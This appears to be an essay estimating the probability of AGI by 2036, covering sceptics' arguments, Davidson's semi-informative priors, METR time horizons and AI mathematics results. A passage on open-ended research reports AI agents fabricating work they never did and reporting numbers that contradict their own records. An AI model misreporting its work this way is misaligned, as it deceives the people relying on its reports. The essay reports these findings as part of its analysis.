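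The question set no deadline. Someone who thinks scaling will never be enough must also think it won't be enough by 2036, so the result counts against the simplest route to AGI. But "unlikely" can mean a 10% or 20% chance, and the question did not ask about new methods. Suppose a respondent gives scaling a 10% chance of producing AGI within ten years and some new method an independent 20% chance. That person would answer "unlikely" and still put the chance of AGI within ten years at 28%.

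Three of the best-known critics of language models each name something the models lack, but none of them has treated AGI as a remote prospect.

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on deep learning, thinks AI needs a "world model". Such a system would learn how the physical world behaves, mostly from video, and plan by predicting the results of its actions. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that works on this. In 2024 he expected human-level AI to take several years, if not a decade.

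Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argues that language models imitate what people say and have no goals of their own in the world. In 2025 he described them as a dead end. He wants agents that learn continually from the consequences of their actions. Yet for years he has put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at about 50%.

Chollet thinks the missing ability is combining pieces learned earlier into a new solution on the spot. By the summer of 2025, before any ARC-AGI-3 results, his estimate of the time until AGI had fallen from about ten years to about five.

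Their forecasts could easily be too optimistic, since all three were working on the ingredient they thought was missing. Even so, accepting their view of the limits of language models is not enough to justify a near-zero probability. One would also have to be almost certain that their research, and everyone else's, will fail for a decade.

### The claimed proof of intractability

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues go further and claim to prove that learning from data cannot produce human-like AI, because the computing required grows too fast to be feasible.

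The paper's proof starts with an imagined engineer who has ideal conditions, including as many examples of human behaviour as she likes and any learning method. She must find a program of limited size that, in a new situation, does what a person might do noticeably more often than chance would. That is a very low standard for "human-like". The proof then shows that if some method could always find such a program in a reasonable time, it could also be used to solve a class of problems called NP-hard, for which almost all computer scientists believe no fast method exists. The paper concludes that there is no fast method for the engineer's task either.

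The problem with "always" is that the proof then covers every possible pattern of behaviour, including ones designed to be as hard to learn as possible. Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that this relies on an unjustified assumption about the data. Human behaviour is one particular, highly structured pattern. To repair the proof, someone would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to show that this pattern is among the hard ones. They would also have to account for the fact that real learning systems favour some patterns over others, which may be why they work.

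The same kind of reasoning would have ruled out things machines already do, such as recognising cats in photographs. Learning an arbitrary rule for labelling images is also intractable, but the rule for labelling cats isn't arbitrary, and neural networks learned it years ago. Van Rooij and colleagues set a standard of noticeably better than chance, which current language models appear to meet in many situations. The theorem may be correct as mathematics, but it gives no reason to lower the probability of AGI by 2036.

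### Whether ten years is enough for a new method

Suppose that Bouchard is right and today's methods are missing something. How quickly could researchers find it and turn it into AGI?

One reader replied to Bouchard's October post by describing how quickly large language models had advanced. In 2018 there were barely more than one or two papers on them, and the best AI could not pass a school science test for thirteen-year-olds. Seven years later there were about 40,000 papers, companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars, and the models could solve new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The reader argued that predicting this in 2018 would have sounded absurd, and that the next method would start with far more computing power and better software.

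Bouchard replied that those seven years had not produced AGI. Even people who expect language models to get there soon usually allow two to seven more years, which puts AGI nine to fourteen years after the first demonstration. This is a reasonable answer for a seven-year window, but a much weaker one for the window that runs to December 2036, because a method demonstrated in 2026 or 2027 could lead to AGI by then at the faster end of that range. Researchers might also be able to add a new method to existing models instead of starting from nothing.

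If Bouchard's six missing ingredients were independent, and each had a 24% chance of arriving within ten years, the chance of getting all six would be about 0.02%. But they are not independent. A system that learned from very few examples would already be close to generalising well, and continual learning would be easier to achieve. If the six amount to two separate problems, each with a 24% chance of being solved, the chance of solving both is almost 6%.

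The bigger problem is that Bouchard does not claim to know how long any of this will take. A footnote in the November post says the point about video is that "we have no idea when it will be solved", not that a solution within seven years is extremely unlikely. The post also allows that the knowledge needed for AGI might come soon or take much longer than a century. Someone who has no idea when a problem will be solved cannot be more than 99.9% sure that it won't be solved by 2032. Bouchard's arguments do support the narrower conclusion that AGI is very unlikely to come from doing more of what developers were doing in 2025.

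The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi makes a related argument about machines that are smarter than people. She considers the claim that one is likely by 2030 baseless, because nobody can say what operations would build one. Anybody who could, she argues, would have built it already. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, replies that the same reasoning would dismiss a forecast of any invention not yet made. Hattiangadi is right that nobody knows how to build such a machine, but that is just as much of a problem for a person who says the chance is nearly zero.

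AI might find the missing method itself, but it was not close to doing so in the autumn of 2026. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested whether AI agents could invent a training technique as good as a recently published one. The agents had never seen the published technique, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. With thousands of dollars of computing time, the best attempt achieved 15% of that technique's gains. The test covered only one technique, and most human researchers would also fail to match a successful paper on demand. Still, the result suggests that finding new methods remained mainly a job for people.

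### Tasks that are hard to check

Some critics accept that AI is advancing quickly but doubt that it is advancing equally on all tasks. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between tasks where success is easy to verify and open-ended tasks.

A good reason to expect such a gap is that reinforcement learning depends on knowing which attempts succeeded. A computer can easily find this out by running code or checking a proof. But if only an expert can tell whether a research plan is sensible, each judgement is slow and expensive, and a model used as the judge may reward work that merely looks good. AI may therefore master very hard tasks that a computer can check before much more ordinary ones that require expert judgement.

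Research contains both kinds. In *REE*, Xuan (2026) gave agents 100 scientific problems, each with a working solution to improve, and scored their results against an expert's. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the experts on 86% of the problems and GPT-6.1 Sol on 81%, and on average the agents were ahead within two hours. The agents' best solutions mostly combined or adapted established methods.

Agents do far worse when they have to decide what would count as an answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) introduces "shadow evaluations", in which an agent takes on the central question of a good unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade the result. According to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a report from *Nature*'s publisher, Kapoor's team gave a system built on Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of computing for each of two questions. The questions were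 how to control a chatbot's personality precisely and how to detect faults in a certain type of neural network.

The system did the engineering without help. It ran hundreds of experiments, wrote a believable literature review and caught its own fabrications. But it settled on a hypothesis too early, did not go back when a method failed, and reviewed its own work too leniently. As results came in, it narrowed its conclusions until they meant very little, and it left much of its time and computing power unused. The authors gave the two papers 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, and rejected both.

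Two papers are a small sample, and the graders had spent months on their own answers to the same questions, which may have made them hard to please. But a larger study had a similar result. For *Into the Unknown*, Welleck (2026) worked with scientists at US national laboratories, who each supplied an unpublished idea for following up a paper and the conditions a good follow-up must meet. Nine agents each wrote fifteen papers. None of the 135 met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or reported numbers that contradicted its own records.

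The gap is therefore real, and it matters a lot under Baumann's definition, because an AI that cannot be trusted to run a research project cannot do every intellectual task. It is harder to say whether the gap is growing, because these studies all date from the second half of 2026 and there are no comparable earlier results to show how quickly agents are improving at open-ended work. A test that requires a paper to meet every condition would also hide most of the progress until quite late. Some of the failures look fixable with better training or stronger checks, and several researchers told *Nature* that a more restrictive harness would have solved some of them. Kapoor, who thinks full automation of open-ended research is still a long way off, plans to repeat the evaluations with newer models. If the scores are still 1 or 2 out of 6 in 2028, that will be much stronger evidence for the sceptics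 than anything available now.

Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they do not argue that AGI is impossible or even distant. They think the pace of change in society will depend more on people and organisations than on capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where "normal" technologies include electricity and the internet. Slow adoption would delay AGI under Baumann's economic definition, but it is weak evidence about whether a capable enough machine will exist by 2036.

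The philosopher Dan Williams is also sceptical, but mostly of the idea that AI will soon improve itself far beyond human ability and immediately transform the world. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) calls his position "responsible AI scepticism". A responsible sceptic accepts what AI can already do and does not confidently predict that deep learning is about to hit a wall. Williams knows of no knockdown argument against his opponents, and thinks the best arguments show at most that they are wrong about speed and scale. AGI in 2035 would be later than they expect but still within the ten-year window.

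## What probability to assign when evidence is thin

Nobody knows how to build AGI, so anyone who estimates its probability has to do so with little evidence. Baumann's *Thoughts on short timelines* describes one of the most common responses, which is that we know too little about the future to be confident either way. On this view, we should spread our probability over a wide range of dates, which leaves perhaps 10% for the next ten years.

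The argument against assigning a very low probability has some appeal. Someone who gives AGI a 1% chance of arriving within ten years is 99% sure that it won't, which is a lot of confidence to have about a technology nobody understands.

### How much a broad distribution settles

In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026), Toby Ord argues that it would be unreasonable to bet heavily on a narrow range of dates, because well-informed people from different fields have disagreed about timelines for years. He adds that even forecasters known for short timelines have broad distributions. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thought 2028 was the most likely single year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. But he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then, and a 10% chance that it would take more than about 25 years.

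Ord's own distribution for transformative AI is broader still, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years and a median of 2038. In a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he said he could not rule out a nine-month timeline.

Ord is right that the range should be wide, but a wide range does not imply any particular probability for the next ten years. Multiplying all of his waiting times by ten gives an 80% interval of 30 to 1,000 years. This distribution is proportionally as wide as his, but its chance of transformative AI within ten years equals his chance within one, which must be below 10% because he gives only 10% to the first three years. His own figures imply around 40% by the end of 2036. The difference comes from where he puts the middle of the distribution, which ignorance gives him no basis for choosing.

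A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version of *Broad Timelines* agreed with Ord that the distribution should be wide but still gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years.

### Ten per cent for everything

Baumann objected that the same reasoning applies to many other events. If ignorance justifies a 10% probability of AGI within ten years, it should also justify 10% for advanced nanotechnology, a major nuclear catastrophe and a complete breakdown of the global financial system. With a long enough list of such events, at least one would be almost certain to happen within the decade, which he thought was wrong given how rarely such things have happened. He concluded that a prior based on ignorance should perhaps give each event a probability much lower than 10%.

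If each event has a 10% chance and they are independent, the chance that none of *k* events happens is 0.9 to the power *k*. The chance of at least one is therefore 34% for four events (AGI and Baumann's three examples), 52% for seven and 90% for 22.

The events may not be independent, and if they tend to happen together, the chance of at least one is lower. But the expected number for seven events at 10% each is still 0.7 a decade, so a person who keeps making such lists should see about seven of these events a century.

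It can be reasonable to expect something crazy every decade while thinking that each particular crazy event is unlikely. Forty independent events with a 2% chance each give a 55% chance of at least one. But it would be absurd to assign 10% to things that happen far less than a tenth of the time. People can imagine an unlimited number of inventions and disasters, so most of them must get much less than 10%. Anyone who assigns 10% to AGI therefore needs a reason other than ignorance, which applies equally to everything else people can imagine.

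As one reader of Baumann's post pointed out, people are not especially ignorant about two of his three examples, nuclear war and financial crises, because there is a historical record of both. By 2018, one country had used nuclear weapons in one war in 73 years, so 10% a decade for some kind of nuclear catastrophe is not obviously too high. Nanotechnology, his third example, is a better comparison because nobody has built the advanced kind. The same reader was happy to give it 10%, guessing that developing it would take about $1 billion of focused funding.

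Baumann also denied that we are as ignorant as the argument assumes. Nobody can predict which hashtags will be popular on Twitter in May 2038, but he thought AGI would come from a broad trend, and broad trends are easier to predict. We do have some evidence, such as the rate of progress in AI, how other technologies developed, and how hard general intelligence seems to be. But in 2018 this evidence did not narrow the estimates much, since the extrapolations from Hanson's poll and the 2016 survey differed by about a factor of ten.

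### Laplace's rule of succession

A formal version of the argument from ignorance does give about 10%. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen on each of the past *N* days. He assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance *p* of rising every day, and that every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is initially equally likely. The chance of another sunrise is then (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2), which is the fraction of successes after adding one imaginary sunrise and one imaginary failure to the count.

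In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson applied Laplace's rule to AGI to show what is wrong with the rule. AI research began at a Dartmouth meeting in 1956, so by 2020 researchers had tried and failed to build AGI for 64 years. The rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in the following year and about 20% by the end of 2036. For the ten years from late 2018, it gives 14%.

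The mistake is to start by assuming that every value of *p* is equally likely. The average value is then one half, which gives the first year of AI research a 50% chance of producing AGI and the first ten years a 91% chance. If each trial lasts a month instead of a year, the chance for the first ten years rises to 99%. Nobody in 1956 should have believed these figures, because people already knew that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year.

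Whether Laplace's rule is applied to months or years hardly matters by now, but the high probability it assigns to AGI at the start still inflates the estimate. Under the rule, the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year is that it hasn't arrived so far. Davidson compares this to guessing that a building which has stood for a month will stand for about one month more. Most buildings last much longer, so this guess would usually put the demolition far too early.

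The rule also gives strangely high probabilities to new projects. If people have tried and failed to build something every year for ten years, the rule gives them a 48% chance of succeeding in the next ten. Baumann's objection also applies in full, since the rule implies that if seven independent projects have each failed for seventy years, there is a 60% chance that at least one will succeed in the coming decade.

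### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson kept the structure of Laplace's rule and replaced the starting point. He imagines someone who goes into isolation in 1956 and receives one update a year. It covers how long people have been trying to build AGI, how many researchers and how much computing power they have, and whether they have succeeded. What should this person believe about AGI by 2036? The answer ignores everything AI systems can actually do, so Davidson means it as a starting point for people to adjust. (Unlike Baumann's AGI, his must also cost no more than a human.)

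The most important input is the first-trial probability, *f*, which is the chance that the first year of research succeeds. After *k* failed years, the chance for the next year falls to 1/(1/*f* + *k*). If *f* is 1/300, for example, seventy failures lower the yearly chance from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. To find the chance of no AGI in the next *m* years, one multiplies the yearly chances of failure together, and nearly all of the terms cancel. After *n* years of failure, the chance of at least one success in the next *m* years is

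P = *m* / (*m* + *n* + 1/*f* − 1)

Laplace's rule is the special case where *f* is one half. The formula assumes a particular amount of uncertainty about *p*. Davidson also tried a version that reacts twice as strongly to failure, but for *f* = 1/300 the probability of AGI by 2036 fell only from 4.2% to 3.6%.

Hardly anyone has an opinion about *f*, the chance of building AGI in 1957. A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an illustrated explanation of the method, objected that it makes no sense to talk about a clear-cut "first trial" and called the approach useless. The objection is fair if *f* has to describe a real event, but *f* can also be judged by the longer-run probabilities it implies. With *f* = 1/300, the formula gives AGI a 25% chance in the first century of research and a 50% chance within 299 years. People can argue sensibly about whether a field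 like AI should have a 25% chance of reaching its main goal within a century, even if the chance for 1957 alone means very little.

Davidson tried to pin *f* down by comparing AGI with four other kinds of achievement.

| Comparison | What it suggests for *f* | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; a conservative estimate is 1/300 and an optimistic one 1/50 | Most |
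| Technology that changes the nature of work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or more strictly below 1/300 | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For the comparison he trusts most, he lists eleven major advances in science and technology, which took a median of 75 years. He chose them from fields that succeeded, which makes the median look too encouraging, and his conservative estimate tries to correct for this. He calls all four arguments fairly weak. His range is 1/1000 to 1/100, with a best guess of about 1/300, and he thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

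The start date matters less than one might expect. Even if we count from 5000 BC, on the grounds that people already wanted to automate their work then, the seven thousand years of failure should not make us very pessimistic, because almost no relevant progress happened in most of them. When Davidson weights each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, all the time before 1956 counts for only 139 to 220 modern years. Including it lowers the probability of AGI by 2036 from 8.9% to between 4% and 5% with *f* = 1/100, and from 4.2% to about 3% with *f* = 1/300.

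### Counting effort instead of years

Far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960, so calendar years are a poor measure of effort. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI. If AI research had grown at 4.3% a year, like American research in general, this would give the same answer as counting calendar years. But the number of AI papers had grown by about 11% a year, so each calendar year contained roughly two and a half times as many trials. This raises his central estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8%.

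He also tries a version in which each trial is a 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system so far. This gives 15%, because computing had become much cheaper and developers were spending much more on it. The estimate depends on forecasts of that spending. GPT-3, the largest system when he wrote, cost about $4.6 million to train, and he assumed that by 2036 the largest training run would cost between $100 million and $100 billion. At $2.50 an hour per chip, the 100,000 processors behind GPT-6 Astra would cost $100 million in about 17 days, so developers have passed his lower figure about a decade early. More trials have therefore failed than he expected, and the number still to come depends on how long spending can keep growing.

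Davidson gives each of the three units equal weight, assigns a 10% probability to AGI being impossible, and allows a small chance that the count should start around 2000. His central estimate is an 8% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, and other inputs he finds plausible give estimates from 1% to 18%.

These numbers cover sixteen years. At a constant hazard rate, 8% becomes about 5% over ten years, and the range becomes 0.6% to 12%. That range includes both Baumann's 1–2% and the 10% he was arguing against, although 10% is close to the top. A careful prior therefore does not show that either side of the 2018 dispute was unreasonable.

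### The prior for the present window

Assuming that no existing system counts as AGI, the field has had seventy years of failure by December 2026. The table applies the formula to both ten-year windows, treating each calendar year as a trial. The figures are new calculations using Davidson's method, and he did not publish them.

| First-trial probability | Even odds, as seen from 1956 | Ten years from late 2018 | Ten years from December 2026 |
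|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1957 | 14% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 2005 | 8.3% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 2055 | 5.8% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 2255 | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 2955 | 0.9% | 0.9% |

The two windows get almost the same prior, because eight more years without AGI are not very surprising to anyone who expected it to take a century or more. So if someone's estimate has risen from 2% in 2018 to 50% now, the change has to come from what AI systems have done since.

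The table also shows what each side in 2018 would have to believe if it relied on the prior alone. To get 10%, a person must think that, as seen from 1956, AGI had even odds of arriving by 1984. To get 1–2%, they must move that date to between about 2380 and 2880. Neither belief is required, but the earlier date is harder to defend, since few ambitious fields reach their main goal within 28 years.

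With *f* = 1/300, counting researchers' effort raises the probability for the present window from 2.6% to about 5% if research keeps growing by 11% a year. Davidson published a similar figure. In his full model, the probability of AGI by the end of 2036 falls from 8% to 4.6% if AGI has not arrived by 2025.

### Is AGI different from the other items on the list?

An obvious reply to Baumann is that large companies are spending enormous sums to build AGI, whereas nobody is trying to cause a financial collapse and many people work to prevent one. This difference is a good reason, based on evidence rather than ignorance, to give AGI a higher probability than a random item on a list of crazy events.

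Davidson replies similarly to the worry that his method would give too much probability to the Messiah's coming or the discovery of the philosopher's stone. No serious scientific field is working towards these things, people have hoped for them for much longer than for AGI, and there is more reason to think they are impossible. Most experts think AGI is possible in principle, and human brains show that general intelligence can exist. The method also doesn't suit events that would give clear warning. For instance, we can rule out a large settlement on Mars in the next few years because somebody would have to start building it first.

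That still leaves technologies that do resemble AGI. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* suggested that the same prior should work for mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality, accurate forecasting more than ten years ahead, and medicine that extends life faster than people age. Davidson had anticipated something like this, so one of his four comparisons limits *f*. He says that if researchers in 2020 were trying to build ten transformative technologies, he would expect fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive within ten years.

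Baumann's objection is much weaker against priors this low. If seven independent technologies each have a 2.6% chance of success within a decade, the chance that at least one succeeds is 17%, compared with 52% if each has a 10% chance. The objection is a good reason not to assign 10% by default to anything we don't understand, but it does not justify lowering the prior for AGI below 2–3%.

### Is any single decade worth far less than 1%?

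Some people think even 2.6% is much too high. One participant in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion about superintelligence, a more demanding target than AGI, argued that it could arrive in any of very many decades, so each should get "way less than 1%" unless there is strong evidence for it. He saw no such evidence, because he thought language models were not on the path to superintelligence.

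This prior requires an extremely long timescale. If the probability is spread evenly at 0.1% per decade, it covers ten thousand years. Davidson's formula gives a similar result, since AGI has a 0.1% chance in the present window only if the probability that it has arrived takes almost 10,000 years from 1956 to reach 50%. It is hard to see what in the history of technology would justify such a long timescale, when his list of major achievements had a median of 75 years.

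Another participant replied that superintelligence is much more likely in a decade like this one, which follows surprisingly fast progress and in which a fair number of experts take the possibility seriously, than in a decade without these signs. A third suggested starting with a 25% chance over the next century, or 2.5% per decade if spread evenly. Dividing that by five for the next decade still leaves 0.5%.

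The sceptic's best example is Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a design for a mechanical computer. In 1843, when computing seemed to be advancing quickly, Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerated ideas of what the machine could do. The first general-purpose electronic computer, ENIAC, arrived a century later. This shows that excitement can come long before success, but it doesn't justify a tiny prior. If the count starts in 1843 instead of 1956, *f* = 1/300 still gives 2.0% for the present window.

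Knowing that several unrelated problems remain would be a better reason for a very low probability. Suppose that AGI needs three separate breakthroughs, that researchers have failed at each for seventy years, and that solving one wouldn't make the others any more likely to be solved. Even with Laplace's generous 12% for each, the chance of getting all three within ten years is about 0.2%. But, as with Bouchard's six missing ingredients, the chance is much higher if the problems are related or one of them is nearly solved. Davidson also modelled AGI development as a long series of steps, without assuming anything about how many were left. After a few decades of AGI research, this model's estimates were within a factor of two of his simpler model's, because only one step might remain.

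### Moving from the prior to a forecast

A prior is only useful if people change it in response to evidence. This is easiest to do with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A prior of 2.6% is odds of about 0.027. If a piece of evidence is ten times more likely if AGI will arrive by 2036 than if it won't, the odds rise tenfold to 0.27, which is a probability of about 21%.

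The same evidence raises a prior of 5.6% to 37%, and Laplace's 12% to 58%. So the choice of prior still matters a great deal after fairly strong evidence, and two people who agree about everything AI has done since 2018 can assign probabilities to AGI that differ by a factor of nearly three.

For the 2018 window, the two sides were not very far apart on this scale, and either could have been right without overwhelming evidence. Starting from 2.7%, evidence that is twice as likely if AGI does not arrive in the window lowers the probability to 1.4%, in the middle of Baumann's range. Evidence that is four times as likely if AGI does arrive raises it to 10%. Baumann thought the quiet years after AlphaGo counted against short timelines, while his opponents thought the growth in computing power counted in favour of them.

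It is easy to count the same evidence twice with this method. If a model passes two exams because it has become better at reasoning, the second pass adds much less than the first, and multiplying by ten for each would be a mistake. The estimate also depends on how likely the evidence would be if AGI were still decades away. An AI passing a bar exam should hardly change the estimate if we'd expect to see that thirty years before AGI as well as five years before. To raise the estimate from 2.6% to above 50%, the evidence as a whole must be at least 37 times as likely if AGI is coming by 2036 as if it isn't.

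## What AI progress since 2018 shows

In 2018 Baumann argued from the lack of ground-breaking results since AlphaGo. He meant results that generalise across domains, which leaves out some of the most celebrated AI work since then. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins so well that two of its makers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, but it can't do anything else. These results come closer to what he asked for:

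- May 2020: OpenAI's GPT-3 translates, answers questions and does simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples, though its only training was to predict text.
- March 2023: GPT-4 passes a simulated bar exam and does well in many other school and professional exams.
- September 2024: OpenAI releases o1, which learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before it answers.
- July 2025: language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.
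- September 2026: GPT-6 Astra learns nearly all the levels of ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games in fewer actions than the median person, and a stronger OpenAI model solves the Navier–Stokes problem.
- November 2026: a proof found with AI settles the Riemann hypothesis.

GPT-3 appeared only about eighteen months after Baumann's post.

Baumann wanted evidence of transfer, and his own example was a system that trains on one game and then plays many others well. Developers have mostly lost interest in building such a system, because training on many things at once works better. Google DeepMind's SIMA (2024), an agent that follows written instructions in 3D video games, is a fairly close test. A version trained on all but one of the games did nearly as well on the missing game, on average, as a version trained on that game alone, though most tasks lasted only about ten seconds. Astra does not literally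 meet his example either, since it trained on far more than one game, but working out the rules of an unfamiliar game without instructions is good evidence of transfer.

AI has since passed two of the tests that Matthew and Brian proposed under the post. Matthew's test was to write, within a decade, news stories that readers could not reliably tell from a journalist's. AI did this in about two years. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) found that people trying to identify GPT-3's short news articles were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One of Brian's tests was to learn Atari games in about as many tries as a person. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) described a system that slightly exceeded the human score on the median game after two hours of play. AI has not yet passed Brian's harder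 test, which is to do the whole job of a corporate executive.

Baumann's argument can be reversed to treat breakthroughs since 2018 as evidence that AGI is near, but the result depends on how they are counted. One invented set of rates is one ground-breaking result a year if AGI is due by 2028 and one a decade if it isn't. At those rates, the quiet years after AlphaGo do support his estimate, and six separate results in the eight years since 2018 favour AGI by 2028 by about 750 to 1. But nearly all six come from one line of work, and counting the whole run of language models as a single breakthrough gives about 130 to 1 in the other direction. An argument this sensitive to counting can't support an estimate of 1–2% in 2018 or 90% now.

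### How METR measures time horizons

The best objection to Baumann at the time was that progress in AI has no agreed scale. METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, is the most influential attempt at one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks that a computer can score. They are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
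2. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do them as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, or an estimate where METR has no reliable timing.
3. Each AI agent attempts every task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.
4. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length.
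5. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length. If *h* is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

P = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *b* sets how fast success falls off. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of only 70 minutes. That makes *b* about 0.6, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third. If the same curve held for very short tasks, the model's 99% horizon would be about twenty seconds. METR does not report 99% horizons, because it would need many more short tasks to measure them, but the calculation shows how far "half the time" is from the reliability most employers expect.

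A horizon of 12 hours refers to tasks that take people 12 hours, and AI agents usually finish these tasks several times faster.

The horizon has grown exponentially, and the estimated rate depends on which models are included. The first three rows below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The last row comes from METR's November 2026 update, as reported in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

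| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| From 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| From 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 update | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The difference between the last two rows doesn't mean much. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though AI had not changed.

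In 2023, GPT-4 could do tasks that take a person about four minutes. According to Faisal, GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a person about a working week. Even people who follow these measurements closely have guessed too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that AI would be able to do 24-hour tasks by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. Within weeks Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours, and in March Cotra (2026) wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

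Baumann expected progress to be smooth, and on this measure it has been. He was wrong to think that this made it slow.

### What the horizons leave out

Some possible measurement errors have little effect on the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human timings and for people who failed a task. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

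Fithian (2026) raises a better objection in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. For an AI, thirty-minute tasks are hardly more difficult than two-minute tasks, but beyond thirty minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, which explains some of the rapid growth after GPT-4. It can't explain the growth since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which already had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025. Reaching a 40-hour week by September 2026 took just over five doublings in eighteen months, all in the range where difficulty rises steadily with length.

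METR has little data on long tasks. In January 2026, only 31 of its 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and it had timed people on just five of those. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the November update, added longer tasks.

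The tasks are also unusually tidy, which matters more for AGI. Agents are compared with someone like a new hire who knows nothing about the project, and a program checks whether each attempt succeeded. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole. In one study listed in METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. METR has found similar exponential trends in other domains, but it expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

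For the November update, METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

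In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam estimates 80% horizons for recent models from their general benchmark scores, and finds them 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI sees in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. At 3.6 months per doubling, a fixed gap of 33 times would mean a delay of only eighteen months. But Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations imply. Four months is too short a period to know whether this will continue, but if it does, METR's trend is little help in predicting when AI will be able to do a whole job.

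### What the mathematics results are worth

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns a function that governs how the primes are distributed, and many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in mathematics. AI had already produced the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Both are among the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million prize. Yam News reported in late November 2026 that P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture and half of the Yang–Mills problem were still open.

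Theoretical computer science has had a similar shock. For decades the best methods for finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero took roughly *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers. Researchers assumed that no method could lower the exponent below 2, and used that assumption to prove many other problems hard. In October 2026 Alman and Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which refutes it and a related assumption about shortest routes through a network. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which they simplified and strengthened. The new exponent is 1.9992, which for a million numbers saves only about 1% of the steps, ignoring constant factors.

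The results show that language models can do more than recombine what people have already written, and that AI can keep a very long argument coherent.

These mathematical results are weaker evidence of an ability to do "any intellectual task", because a computer can check a proof, mathematics needs no knowledge of a particular client or office, and a model does not have to wait six months to find out whether a decision was good. In 2018 most people would probably have expected an AI that could settle the Riemann hypothesis to be able to design a decent test for other AIs. The models of November 2026 apparently could not, so an AI's success at a task that people find very hard does not show that it can do everything they find easier.

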